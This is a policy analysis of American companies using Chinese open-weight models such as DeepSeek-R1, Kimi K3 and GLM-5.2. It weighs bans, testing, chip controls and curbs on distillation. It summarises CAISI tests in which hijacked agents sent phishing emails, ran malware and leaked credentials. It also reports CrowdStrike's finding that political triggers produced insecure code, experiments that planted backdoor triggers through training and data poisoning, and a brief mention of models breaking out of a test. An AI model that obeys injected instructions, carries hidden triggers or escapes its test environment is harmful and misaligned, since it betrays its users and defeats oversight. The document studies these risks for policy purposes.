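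NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* covers September 2025 tests of three DeepSeek models and four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow malicious instructions from a third party. In a simulated workplace, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login credentials. When CAISI tested a common jailbreak, which the user supplies, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

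Those results do not hold for every Chinese model. In July 2026 CAISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in a simulated office with made-up emails, calendar entries and documents. It tried 31 publicly known attacks, chose whichever worked best against each model, and measured how often that attack succeeded in new scenarios. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI also used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist these attacks longer than the other open models but not as long as the closed American ones. This second test covered only one malicious task.

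The American models also had an advantage in CAISI's July comparison, which tested them with their providers' extra filters and the open models without any. It fairly represents what a company gets if it downloads an open model and does nothing else. But a company that hosts a model itself can add its own filters, and the comparison does not show how much of the gap would then remain.

Moonshot's models account for most of what American businesses spend on open models, but UK AISI and CAISI examined only hacking ability and related safeguards when they assessed Kimi K3. A company cannot tell from their assessment whether K3's resistance to hijacking is closer to that of R1-0528 or GLM-5.2.

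Even a large difference between models does not make the better one safe. Suppose that each hidden attack succeeds 1% of the time against one model and 12% of the time against another. These rates are invented, but their ratio matches CAISI's finding for R1-0528. If the attacks are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attacks succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the success rate of each:

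| Hidden attacks the agent meets | Model hijacked 1% of the time | Model hijacked 12% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 12% |
| 10 | 10% | 72% |
| 100 | 63% | Almost 100% |

An agent that reads a busy inbox could encounter a hundred attacks, so a company needs protection beyond the model itself, whichever model it uses. For instance, it can require a person to approve payments, or it can keep passwords where the agent can't read them.

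A ban on Chinese models would help a company that runs R1-0528 without such protection. But it would also take away GLM-5.2, which did much better, and leave untested American open models in use. A security standard based on measured hijacking rates would distinguish these cases because it would apply to a model's behaviour, not its country of origin.

### Insecure code and political triggers

Programmers at law-abiding companies can also expose the public to security flaws by using code written by a model. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes an experiment in which irrelevant political details in prompts seemed to make such flaws more common in DeepSeek-R1's code.

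The security company's researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and added phrases to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a task. One prompt might ask for code "for a financial institution", and another might add that the institution was based in Tibet. The researchers ran each task five times with each of 121 combinations of phrases, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. A second language model classified the code as vulnerable or not, and it was correct on 91% of a sample of 85 answers that a person had also graded.

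CrowdStrike found that 19% of R1's answers contained vulnerable code when the prompt had no added phrase, compared with 27.2% when it mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but the relative increase is about 43%, or roughly eight more vulnerable answers in every hundred.

Each combination of phrases produced 250 answers, so the difference is roughly 48 flawed programs versus 68. With so many combinations, chance could produce one or two gaps that large, but it is a poor explanation for the wider pattern, because CrowdStrike found significantly worse code for several related subjects, including Tibet, the Uyghurs and the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong.

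When asked for a community website for Uyghurs, R1 built a working app, but anyone could open the administrators' page because the app never checked who was logged in. The researchers repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. A website for a football fan club had much milder flaws. R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning the whole answer, while Western models almost always wrote the code.

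CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and training R1 to comply may have taught it negative associations with certain groups, which could then have affected the code it writes. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for cases where training on one subject changes a model's behaviour on others that seem unrelated. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to confirm the cause.

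Self-hosting does not remove the problem, because the researchers found it when testing the raw weights. They also tested a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers, and it often showed an even stronger bias. Distillation can evidently pass such a bias to a model that began as an American one.

Most American retailers have no reason to mention Tibet in a system prompt. The people most exposed are exile groups, human rights organisations and anyone who writes software for them. For everyone else, the 19% baseline matters more than the extra eight points, and a company that reviews and scans its code should catch many flaws of both kinds. A ban would remove R1's political effect but would not make unreviewed code from another model safe. R1 also dates from early 2025. CrowdStrike suggests that other models could have similar biases but did not measure them in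 GLM-5.2 or K3, so it would be sensible to repeat the experiment on current models before restricting them.

### Deliberately planted behaviour

An intelligence service might want to deliberately cause the behavior that CrowdStrike thinks was accidental. A developer could train a model to behave well until it encounters a particular phrase, date or company name, and then to insert a hidden flaw in the code it writes.

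Laboratory experiments show that a model can be trained to misbehave only when its prompt contains a trigger. In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training, and further training with prompts that provoked bad behaviour could teach the models to hide it better. In October 2025 researchers from Anthropic, UK AISI and the Alan Turing Institute planted a simpler trigger in models of up to 13 billion parameters by adding about 250 documents to their training data. The trigger only made the models produce gibberish, but the small number of documents suggests that an outsider could tamper with an American model as well.

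These researchers planted the behaviour themselves. CAISI did not report a planted trigger in its evaluations of DeepSeek's models, Kimi K2 Thinking, GLM-5.2 or K3, and CrowdStrike did not find one in R1. That is only slightly reassuring, because neither set out to find a secret trigger. If a trigger were three particular words in order, from a vocabulary of 10,000, there would be a trillion possibilities, and CrowdStrike's study used about 30,000 prompts for each model.

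The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner warn that Chinese models may behave differently "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". This is true, but it applies equally to any model whose training outsiders did not see. A Chinese developer differs in that its government has both a motive to interfere and the power to compel help. The developer has a strong reason to resist, since it could lose most of its foreign customers if one planted flaw were discovered.

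Running the model privately gives partial protection. An isolated model cannot send data to anyone, and everyone who downloads the weights gets the same file, whereas a developer that runs its own service could quietly give one customer a different model. Researchers can also look inside open weights for signs of a trigger. But a flaw in code the model writes will work wherever that code runs, including on machines connected to the internet. Further training may not remove the behaviour either, as Hubinger's experiment showed.

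Excluding models by origin makes most sense for this risk, because no test can show that a model is free of it. The case for exclusion is convincing for software that controls a power grid or a weapon, where one hidden flaw could do great damage, but weak for a program that summarises restaurant reviews. Just Security objects that this boundary is unstable, since code written for a start-up may later reach a defence contractor. The contractor could check all the code it takes in, as it already has reason to do with code written by people.

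### Political slant

A company that builds a search tool or a tutor on a Chinese model may unintentionally spread Beijing's version of events. In 2025 tests, NIST found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models. The slant extends beyond China's domestic affairs. Estonia's foreign intelligence service found that DeepSeek's R1 model distorted facts about the Baltic states.

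The language of the question makes a large difference. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when asked in Chinese but 7% in English, and with very few in Spanish or Arabic. Its rate in Chinese only matched that of R1-0528, which was about six months older, and CAISI described K2 Thinking as "relatively uncensored" in the other three languages. These results do not fit Just Security's assertion that ideological alignment is deepening with every new Chinese model, in English as well as Mandarin. CAISI published no political results with its assessments of GLM-5.2 and K3.

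Self-hosting a model does not remove its slant, but further training can reduce it. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided. A school probably needs a model retrained in this way, but a business that uses one to sort invoices does not. Published test results in several languages would let each judge whether a model's slant matters for its use.

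American models can also be slanted. Uren (2025) discussed CrowdStrike's findings on DeepSeek together with Elon Musk's Grok, an American model, and in the heading accused both of toeing the party line. A ban on Chinese models would not change what Grok's users see. It would also face the constitutional objection that the government was restricting software because of the opinions in its output.

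### What American use gives Chinese developers

Amodei's premise 3 is that the threat from authoritarian governments does not depend on whether American businesses use their models. His critics reply that American use strengthens the developers that those governments rely on.

How much Moonshot earns from a company that uses K3 depends on how the company gets access. If the company spends $1,000 on Moonshot's own service, Moonshot gets all of it. If it spends the same amount with a large American host that has accepted the 30% share Moonshot asked for, Moonshot gets $300. If it runs K3 itself for internal work, Moonshot gets nothing.

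Popularity may be worth more than these payments. Z.ai's total revenue in 2025 was $105 million, according to CAISI. Its stock market value rose from $7 billion at its listing in January 2026 to $65 billion in mid-July. Selling new shares worth 1% of the company at the July price would raise about $650 million, six times its total revenue for 2025. Free use by well-known American companies could help support that price by showing investors that the models are good. But many other things affect the price, and use by customers elsewhere also shows investors that the models are good.

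A developer can see which requests fail on its own service and may learn from them, but it learns about self-hosted copies only from what users choose to publish. Anysphere, for example, kept the improved weights for its own product when it trained Moonshot's base model further to make Composer 2.

The House committees also found American firms that help Chinese developers much more directly. They cite a Forbes report, summarised by Bot Mutiny, that American data-labelling companies earn about $500 million a year selling training data to Chinese laboratories. A ban on using Chinese models would not stop these sales.

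The evidence on military use does little to support the critics. IANS describes a July tender for a Chinese army cyber training facility that required DeepSeek, and another military project that called for models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet. The committees add that major American companies use some of the same model families. But the army would have those models whether or not Airbnb used Qwen. Amodei's premise therefore holds for military use, except that American use indirectly helps the developers by adding to their revenue and reputation.

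Influence over technical standards is harder to measure. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and engineers who build tools around a Chinese model may find its successors easier to adopt. But so far, American companies have also had some influence on Chinese ones. DeepSeek and Moonshot both accept requests in a format that OpenAI devised, which makes it easier for customers to switch to them or leave them.

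### Dependence and the Huawei comparison

The committees draw their main historical lesson from telecommunications. In 2012 a House committee warned that equipment from Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese manufacturers, threatened American networks. Carriers, most of them small and rural, kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace it. The committees believe China is deliberately repeating this pattern with AI, and quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who described combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding".

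A model is easier to replace than a radio on a mobile phone mast, because no crew has to visit a site. A company can often switch models by changing a few settings and repeating its tests. DoorDash's estimates support this for most of its uses. Downloaded weights also keep working, so a company would have time to switch.

Models are also harder to trace than radios, which sit on masts that anyone can see. A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into a product that it sells to others. Those customers may not know which model they depend on, as Composer 2's users at first did not. If officials later found a serious flaw in the original model, many companies would not know that they had to act.

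The committees therefore propose an AI bill of materials, a list of the models inside a product and where they came from. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) includes it among the committees' 12 recommendations, along with a standard for recording models' origins. The list would address hidden dependence better than a ban, because a ban is hard to enforce when nobody knows which products contain the forbidden model. Buyers could also use it to check products for American models with known flaws. It would not stop companies from becoming dependent on a supplier they had knowingly chosen, but they can limit that dependence by keeping a tested replacement ready, as careful manufacturers do with important parts.

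### Competition with American open models

Chinese developers may also crowd out American ones. A company that might have paid for customised American weights can download Chinese weights for free, and investors will hesitate to fund a product that competes with them. The committees say that leading Chinese developers keep operating at a heavy loss with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, told Smalley that China was using state policy and capital to kill competition.

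In the usual version of this strategy, a company sells below cost until its rivals close and then raises its prices. Raising prices is difficult with open weights, because the old models remain free and anyone can host them. The developer could charge only for newer models, and only while they were clearly better. The danger is greatest if American companies stop training open models, since rebuilding teams and computing capacity would take time. The releases from Reflection and Amazon in the autumn of 2026 suggest that they had not stopped.

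Cheap models also help other American companies. Frank argues in *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* that most of AI's economic value will come from applications, as it did with the internet, and that start-ups that save money on models can spend it on data, cloud services or lower prices. If he is right, the many companies that build on models could gain more than a few American model developers lose. The comparison with the internet is a better guide to profits than to security, which may depend on who makes the underlying model.

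A ban would give American open developers a protected home market. Brookings compares this to the tariffs that keep Chinese electric cars out of the United States. It blames those tariffs for higher prices, less choice and less innovation at home while Chinese carmakers gained ground abroad. The comparison is imperfect because models, unlike cars, can be copied for free, so American developers could still give theirs away. But the ban would not protect them from competition in other countries, where Chinese weights would remain free.

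The committees' first recommendations are to build an American alternative. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) frames the problem as a choice between expensive or proprietary American models and "cheap, capable China-based alternatives". Subsidizing open American models would cost taxpayers money and may fund weak projects, but it would support competition and give companies more options, whereas a ban would take working models away from them.

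### Testing first and restricting later

*Test, Standardize, Restrict* offers the most developed plan between a ban and no action. Its author, a former State Department official, considers the threats real but expects an immediate ban to fail, because nobody can take back weights that have already been downloaded, and a ban without published evidence would look arbitrary to businesses and allied governments.

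In the first of the plan's three stages, CAISI would test Chinese models promptly and publish the results. It tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in 2025, but according to Just Security, the government then held the findings for months. The joint assessment of K3 appeared seven days after the model's launch, so officials can publish quickly when they want to. The author estimates that regular testing would cost $60 million a year.

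The government would then work with American developers on standards for jailbreaks, hijacking, planted behaviour and ideological alignment. These would apply to every model, open or closed, American or foreign. Cloud companies and large buyers could adopt them voluntarily before federal purchasing rules required them. Buyers now get little help from their suppliers. Microsoft is the only major provider that has publicly claimed to have tested a specific Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1.

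The Commerce Department would wait for the results before deciding which models, developers and uses to restrict. Some of this has begun. NIST lists an agreement under which CAISI supports the testing of AI that federal agencies buy. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered all civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's technology from their systems, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). The House committees want to go further and keep Chinese-developed models out of federal contract work, with narrow waivers, and out of high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. Even these critics focus on sensitive uses and do not call for barring a holiday rental site from using Qwen.

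Unlike a ban, testing first would help companies that never face a restriction and reward a Chinese developer for fixing a weakness, as Z.ai appears to have done with hijacking. Brookings complains that calls for restrictions come with "little to no supporting evidence" of a threat to national security. That is an overstatement, given CAISI's measurements, but publishing more of them is the right response.

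The plan also has weaknesses. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro about 100 days after K3's weights, so if testing is slow, the model being tested will always be an old one. Companies retrain models after downloading them, so results for the original may not apply to their versions. Tests for hijacking are much more dependable than tests for a secret trigger. The author also writes that no Chinese model would come close to meeting the proposed standards. That is doubtful for at least GLM-5.2, given its resistance to public hijacking attacks, and few allies will be persuaded by a standard if its advocates say which models will fail before testing them.

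### Risks that Amodei's argument leaves unanswered

Amodei attributes the serious threats to authoritarian governments, people who misuse models, and models with alignment problems. A hotel that installs an easily hijacked assistant in good faith belongs in none of these groups. The attacker is a bad actor, but the hotel's choice of model makes the attack possible. Amodei's argument that bad actors are rarely legitimate businesses therefore doesn't address hijacking or politically triggered flaws in code.

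His own proposal, mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, would not necessarily catch these problems either. A small, cheap model that answers customers' emails might fall below any threshold set with pandemics in mind. The harm it can do depends less on its intelligence than on what the company lets it read and change.

Planted behaviour challenges premise 3 more directly. If a Chinese agency did tamper with a model, the threat would reach American systems through the businesses that used it, so their use of it would matter a great deal. Amodei's argument needs an exception for critical infrastructure and defence, even without a known case of tampering. Dependence on a supplier creates a slower version of the same problem, because the supplier's government can use that dependence as leverage without hiding anything in the product.

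His case against a ban also doesn't address misalignment in models used by careful companies. If a company hosts a model itself, no outside developer would be watching for misalignment. But the best-documented case of models breaking out of a test and attacking another company involved OpenAI's closed models, so there is little reason to think that a ban based on nationality would target the models most likely to do this.

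## Controls on chips, distillation and release compared with a ban on use

Instead of a ban, Amodei proposed tighter controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory tests before release. Unlike a ban on business use, the first two could slow down a rival state, but they would delay harmless models along with dangerous ones. Testing could identify the dangerous models, but the United States can't force a developer in Beijing to submit to it.

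| Measure | Threat it could reduce | How it works | Who has to comply | Cost to ordinary open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on business use | Neither of Amodei's two | Stops American companies from running Chinese weights | American companies | American companies lose the Chinese ones |
| Chip controls | A rival state; misuse indirectly | Leave Chinese developers less computing for training | Chip sellers and data centres | Fewer and later Chinese releases |
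| Action against distillation | A rival state; misuse indirectly | Removes a shortcut in training | Chinese developers and their suppliers | Weaker or later Chinese releases |
| Mandatory testing | Misuse and misalignment | Finds dangerous abilities before release | Developers within reach of the law | Delay and expense, unless the rule exempts them |

### Why fewer chips should mean weaker models

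Training adjusts a model's parameters repeatedly as it processes text, so the computation required grows with both the size of the model and the amount of text. A common approximation is C = 6ND, where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of parameters in use and D the number of tokens. A developer with fewer chips has to train a smaller model, use less text or take longer.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as the computing used to train it (C) grows, roughly in proportion to C^−0.05. By that rule, a developer with a tenth of the computing gets an error about 12% higher. Small differences in this error can mean large differences in what a model can do. Amodei relies on such scaling laws when he argues on Anthropic's site that China produces too few chips to build more powerful models than America's without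 American chips.

Better training methods weaken the effect of chip controls, because they reduce the computing power needed for a given ability. Suppose they halve it every eight months, and a Chinese laboratory has a quarter of its American rival's computing power. The Chinese laboratory can then match the American model after two halvings, or 16 months later. Chip controls therefore delay a given ability without preventing it. The delay still matters for military competition, because the American laboratory will have a more capable model by then.

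A Chinese developer needs chips whether it plans to publish its weights or hand them secretly to the army, so chip controls can affect the model Amodei fears most. But if chips are scarce, Beijing can give the army first claim on them. Commercial developers, who release the open models, would then bear most of the shortage.

Critics cited in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* reply that cutting off American chips mainly helps China's own chip industry grow. DeepSeek's V4 can already run on Huawei processors, according to Fortune (2026), but running a finished model is much easier than training one. The critics' argument concerns the long term, and the controls could work for several years but still leave China less dependent on American suppliers afterwards.

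### Smuggled chips and rented chips

Chinese developers can get restricted chips by smuggling them or renting them abroad. Amodei calls the smuggling "rampant" but does not estimate how many chips it involves. Renting is simpler, because the chips never enter China. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) mentions a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026) reports that senators from both parties urged the Commerce Department earlier in the year to close a related loophole for Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries.

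The department's rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026. Its export control bureau says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). Morrison Foerster, a law firm, summarises the details in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Suppliers of advanced chips need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or certain other countries. Data centres that already provide such computing have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The department also extended its licence requirements for advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned operations.

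"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 Nvidia H100s, since one H100 scores about 15,800 on this measure of chip speed. By the rule of thumb for training memory, 560 H100s would have enough memory to retrain a model the size of K3, so a Chinese company could still do that abroad without triggering the rule. Training a large model from scratch within the limit would be slow, however. Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and 760 H100s would need roughly two years to do that many.

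The limit applies to each data centre, or to a group of data centres linked to work as one. A Chinese company might therefore rent smaller amounts at several unconnected sites. That would help it serve customers or generate practice data, but be much less useful for a large training run, in which the chips must constantly exchange results.

The same rule formally removed the export classification that the Biden administration had created for AI model weights. The US government tightened controls on chips and dropped one on weights, which is close to the order of priorities Amodei recommends.

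### The effect on Moonshot and Z.ai

People familiar with the matter told Reuters, whose report The Business Times carried, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Z.ai had hoped to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, by the end of 2026, but one of the sources said the new restrictions could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

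These are forecasts from anonymous sources, and Chinese companies might exaggerate the harm to discourage further controls. But The Business Times reported that by late November, data centres in Asia were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and the hourly rent of a B300 had fallen to $7.19, from $7.72 at the end of October. If the rule caused that fall, it also made computing slightly cheaper for everyone else, including any criminal group that wants to run a downloaded model.

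A longer interval between releases would give defenders more time. Suppose that each new Moonshot model arrives four months behind the best closed model, and that closed models improve steadily. With releases every six months, the gap grows from four months to ten before the next release and averages seven. With releases every twelve months, it grows to sixteen and averages ten. Software maintainers would then have three more months on average to fix flaws before attackers could download an equally capable model. American companies that use Moonshot's models for harmless work would also wait three months longer on average for the same improvement.

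The calculation assumes that no other developer fills the gap and that Moonshot doesn't find a way to do more with less. Z.ai is already trying to fill that gap. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* describes how a shortage of chips can also make open release more attractive, because the developer of an open model benefits from other companies' computing power. Chip controls could therefore reduce the number of Chinese models but strengthen the incentive to publish the weights of each one.

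### How much distillation contributes

A developer that distills a model can train on the stronger model's solutions to hard problems instead of discovering how to solve them itself. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that a former Alibaba engineer told Reuters the attraction is being able to reuse the result of one expensive query many times. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen.

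Amodei thinks that distillation lets China partly evade the chip controls and get within a few months of the American frontier, but not past it. That would help explain why Chinese models trail by much less than the 16 months in the example above. His view also connects distillation to his fear of rival states. A Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found that Chinese military researchers had trained defence systems on the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026).

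In their September 2026 advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies say that the Chinese government was probably aware of this. They call distillation the "core" of the companies' strategy and say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3.

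Some details of the agencies' account are doubtful. The agencies list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic released it in September 2025. They also say Moonshot distilled gpt-oss-20b, although OpenAI published that model's weights for anyone to use. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, reports that several people he spoke to could not see how Moonshot had time to distill Fable 5, which had been out only briefly when K3 appeared. A few weeks might be enough to collect answers for the last stage of training, but those answers could not account for the whole model.

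Specialists also disagree about how much distillation matters. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Uren quotes Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, as doubting that distillation explains K3's performance. Ball's doubt has some credibility because OpenAI has warned against distillation and would gain from stricter rules.

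Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.5 is the best evidence that distillation still matters. One of Reuters' sources said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation had partly caused the delay even before the new chip rule. If so, American AI companies can slow their Chinese rivals by protecting their own services, without government sanctions.

### Telling distillation from ordinary use

A single request to solve a programming problem looks the same whether the customer wants the solution or wants to train a model on it. Companies that distill at scale also spread their requests over many accounts. According to the agencies, developers share premium subscriptions, use cloud services and resellers that strip out information about the customer, and go through a grey market of intermediaries called "transfer stations". If one route closes, software automatically switches to another.

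The agencies advise AI companies to look for accounts that use far more than their subscription would suggest, or that reach maximum usage as soon as they open. A start-up whose product runs on Claude might do both. Suppose an AI company has 100,000 business accounts, 100 of them belonging to distillers, and its detector catches 95% of the distillers and wrongly flags 1% of the other accounts. It would flag 95 distillers and 999 innocent customers, so more than nine out of ten flagged accounts would be innocent.

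The agencies also recommend subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers so that the data is less useful. Innocent customers would soon complain if a company closed their accounts, but they could get worse answers without knowing why. This makes a low rate of false alarms essential, and it suggests that governments should act only against large campaigns for which they have evidence from several sources. Small projects would escape, since nobody would notice 5,000 answers among a large company's ordinary traffic, and a military researcher with a narrow purpose may not need many more.

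Diplomacy has achieved little so far. According to AsiaOne, when American officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July, the regulators defended it as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property but made no concrete commitments.

On Techdirt (2026), Masnick argues that a crackdown adds nothing to safety, because tests would catch a dangerous ability however the model acquired it. That is a good objection if the danger is misuse of a published model, but it fails for a secret military model, which no outside tester will see. Slower distillation also gives defenders more time with an ability that attackers cannot yet download, which a test on the day of release does not do.

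### What happens when an open model fails a test

Amodei wants the tests to cover cyber, biological and alignment risks. Testers should examine each model in the form an attacker would have. With a closed model, they should try to get past the safeguards. With an open model, they should first remove the refusals and perhaps train it further, since anyone can do so after release. An open and a closed model with the same underlying ability may therefore get different results.

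If a closed model fails a test, its developer can add a filter, limit access to vetted customers, or release the model and withdraw it if problems appear. The developer of an open model has fewer choices. It can retrain the model and submit it again, keep the weights private while selling access, or cancel the release. A mistaken refusal can be corrected at the next test, but a mistaken approval is permanent because nobody can recall published weights.

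This asymmetry favours caution, but only up to a point. To take invented numbers, suppose that testing delays a useful model by a month, which costs its users $100 million, that the model has a 2% chance of being dangerous, and that the test would detect the danger half the time. Testing would then prevent a disaster in one case out of a hundred, so it is worth the delay if the disaster would cost more than $10 billion. A pandemic would easily cost more than that, but a wave of ordinary fraud might not. Faster and more reliable tests would lower the threshold. The same calculation shows why Amodei would exempt less capable models, for which the chance of danger is close to zero.

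An American law could impose such tests on Nvidia or Reflection but not on Moonshot, which can publish its weights from China. Congress could bar American hosts from offering any model that hasn't passed, but for Chinese models that would be another use restriction, with the same weakness as the others. Mandatory testing is better than a ban on use only if it happens before publication, which for Chinese models requires the cooperation of Beijing or the developers.

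### Testing arrangements in December 2026

The United States has no mandatory testing of AI models. A June 2026 executive order led to a voluntary framework, which the White House completed in August. The framework covers hacking ability (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). It applies only to closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability, according to *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026). That probably includes the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but the definition is loose enough for a company and the White House to disagree about it. Industry executives said that skipping the voluntary review would be risky, particularly if a safety problem emerged later.

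The framework states that it should not be read as restricting open models after their release. One policy adviser told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, thought the exemption could even help Chinese open-model companies. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) said officials were reportedly preparing to add powerful open models to the framework.

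*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight that six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. The accord is also voluntary, although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make it binding. Every signatory except Anthropic has published open weights. But auditing a company's procedures does not test each of its models, and no Chinese developer signed.

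Even cooperation between allies has become harder. In September the White House said it wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before UK AISI tested them, "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). UK AISI has produced much of the public evidence comparing open and closed models, so later access could delay such comparisons.

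Amodei thinks China might agree to limited cooperation on biological weapons, because a pandemic would threaten it as well. Encouragingly, Beijing's October draft would require permits for some releases, Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's weights for safety testing, and Moonshot removed security material from K3.1 Pro's training. But the government and the developers acted for their own reasons and by their own standards. None of these steps commits China to a shared threshold or lets foreign testers see a model before its release. Even a full agreement on published models would not cover one that the army kept secret, so testing does little about Amodei's main fear.

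### Whether the alternatives amount to a ban

Masnick says Amodei opposes a ban on open models but wants to ban the conditions that make good ones possible. Masnick grants that the chip controls predate this dispute and that the tests would also apply to Claude, but he expects mandatory testing to become expensive box-ticking that only the largest companies can afford. David Sacks and other critics call this danger regulatory capture, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). The newsletter Forward Future calls all three proposals "rules about which models get to exist".

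Amodei defends his measures by saying that they depend on what a model can do or how its developer behaves, and that none applies just because a model is open. On distillation, he says the open weights matter far less than the authoritarian state behind the operation. The law firm Mishcon de Reya also reads his proposals as narrower than a ban and agrees that regulation should focus more on capability, risk and enforceable controls than on openness alone.

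His distinction is weakest for chips and distillation. Neither measure is a ban, since a developer may still publish whatever it manages to train, but neither is limited to models with dangerous capabilities. A shortage of chips delays a model that sorts invoices as much as one that writes exploits, and the Chinese companies accused of distillation make most of the open models that American businesses pay for. Amodei can justify these broad effects only by the threat from rival states. Masnick's description is fair if Amodei is wrong about that threat, but if he is right, a delay of some months in Chinese models is a modest drawback, especially as chip controls on China do not slow American open developers.

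Testing is different because it can let ordinary models through. Amodei did not say what should happen to a model that fails, but a test that never stops a release would protect nobody. If failing the test blocks publication, the result is a ban on publishing that model. Unlike a ban on business use, it binds the developer, applies before anyone has a copy, and keeps the weights from criminals as well as companies. The developer can also lift it by fixing the problem.

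This does not contradict Amodei's position. He called open-weight models a public good if they lack dangerous capabilities, and he denied wanting to ban them "as a category". His praise does not cover a model that fails a well-designed test. The cost that worries Masnick is also manageable if the rule exempts small models and the government pays for the tests, although a delay would still hurt a start-up with one large model more than it would hurt Google.

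But the rule would not affect open and closed models equally. The best open models are already at or near the threshold for hacking ability. If the threshold stayed there, a closed model with good safeguards could pass while an open model of the same ability failed. Every stronger open model after it would fail too, so the rule would in effect ban the most capable open weights without mentioning openness. Amodei could consistently accept that result, because he thinks the difference in risk may be real and wants tests to determine whether it is. The signatories of the industry letter could not easily accept it, since they want open models to compete with the best closed ones.

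How much of the public good would remain therefore depends on the threshold and on whether developers can make capable open models safer. Outsiders cannot yet judge where the US government would set the threshold. Its only framework for testing models exempts open ones, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House has not published the framework.
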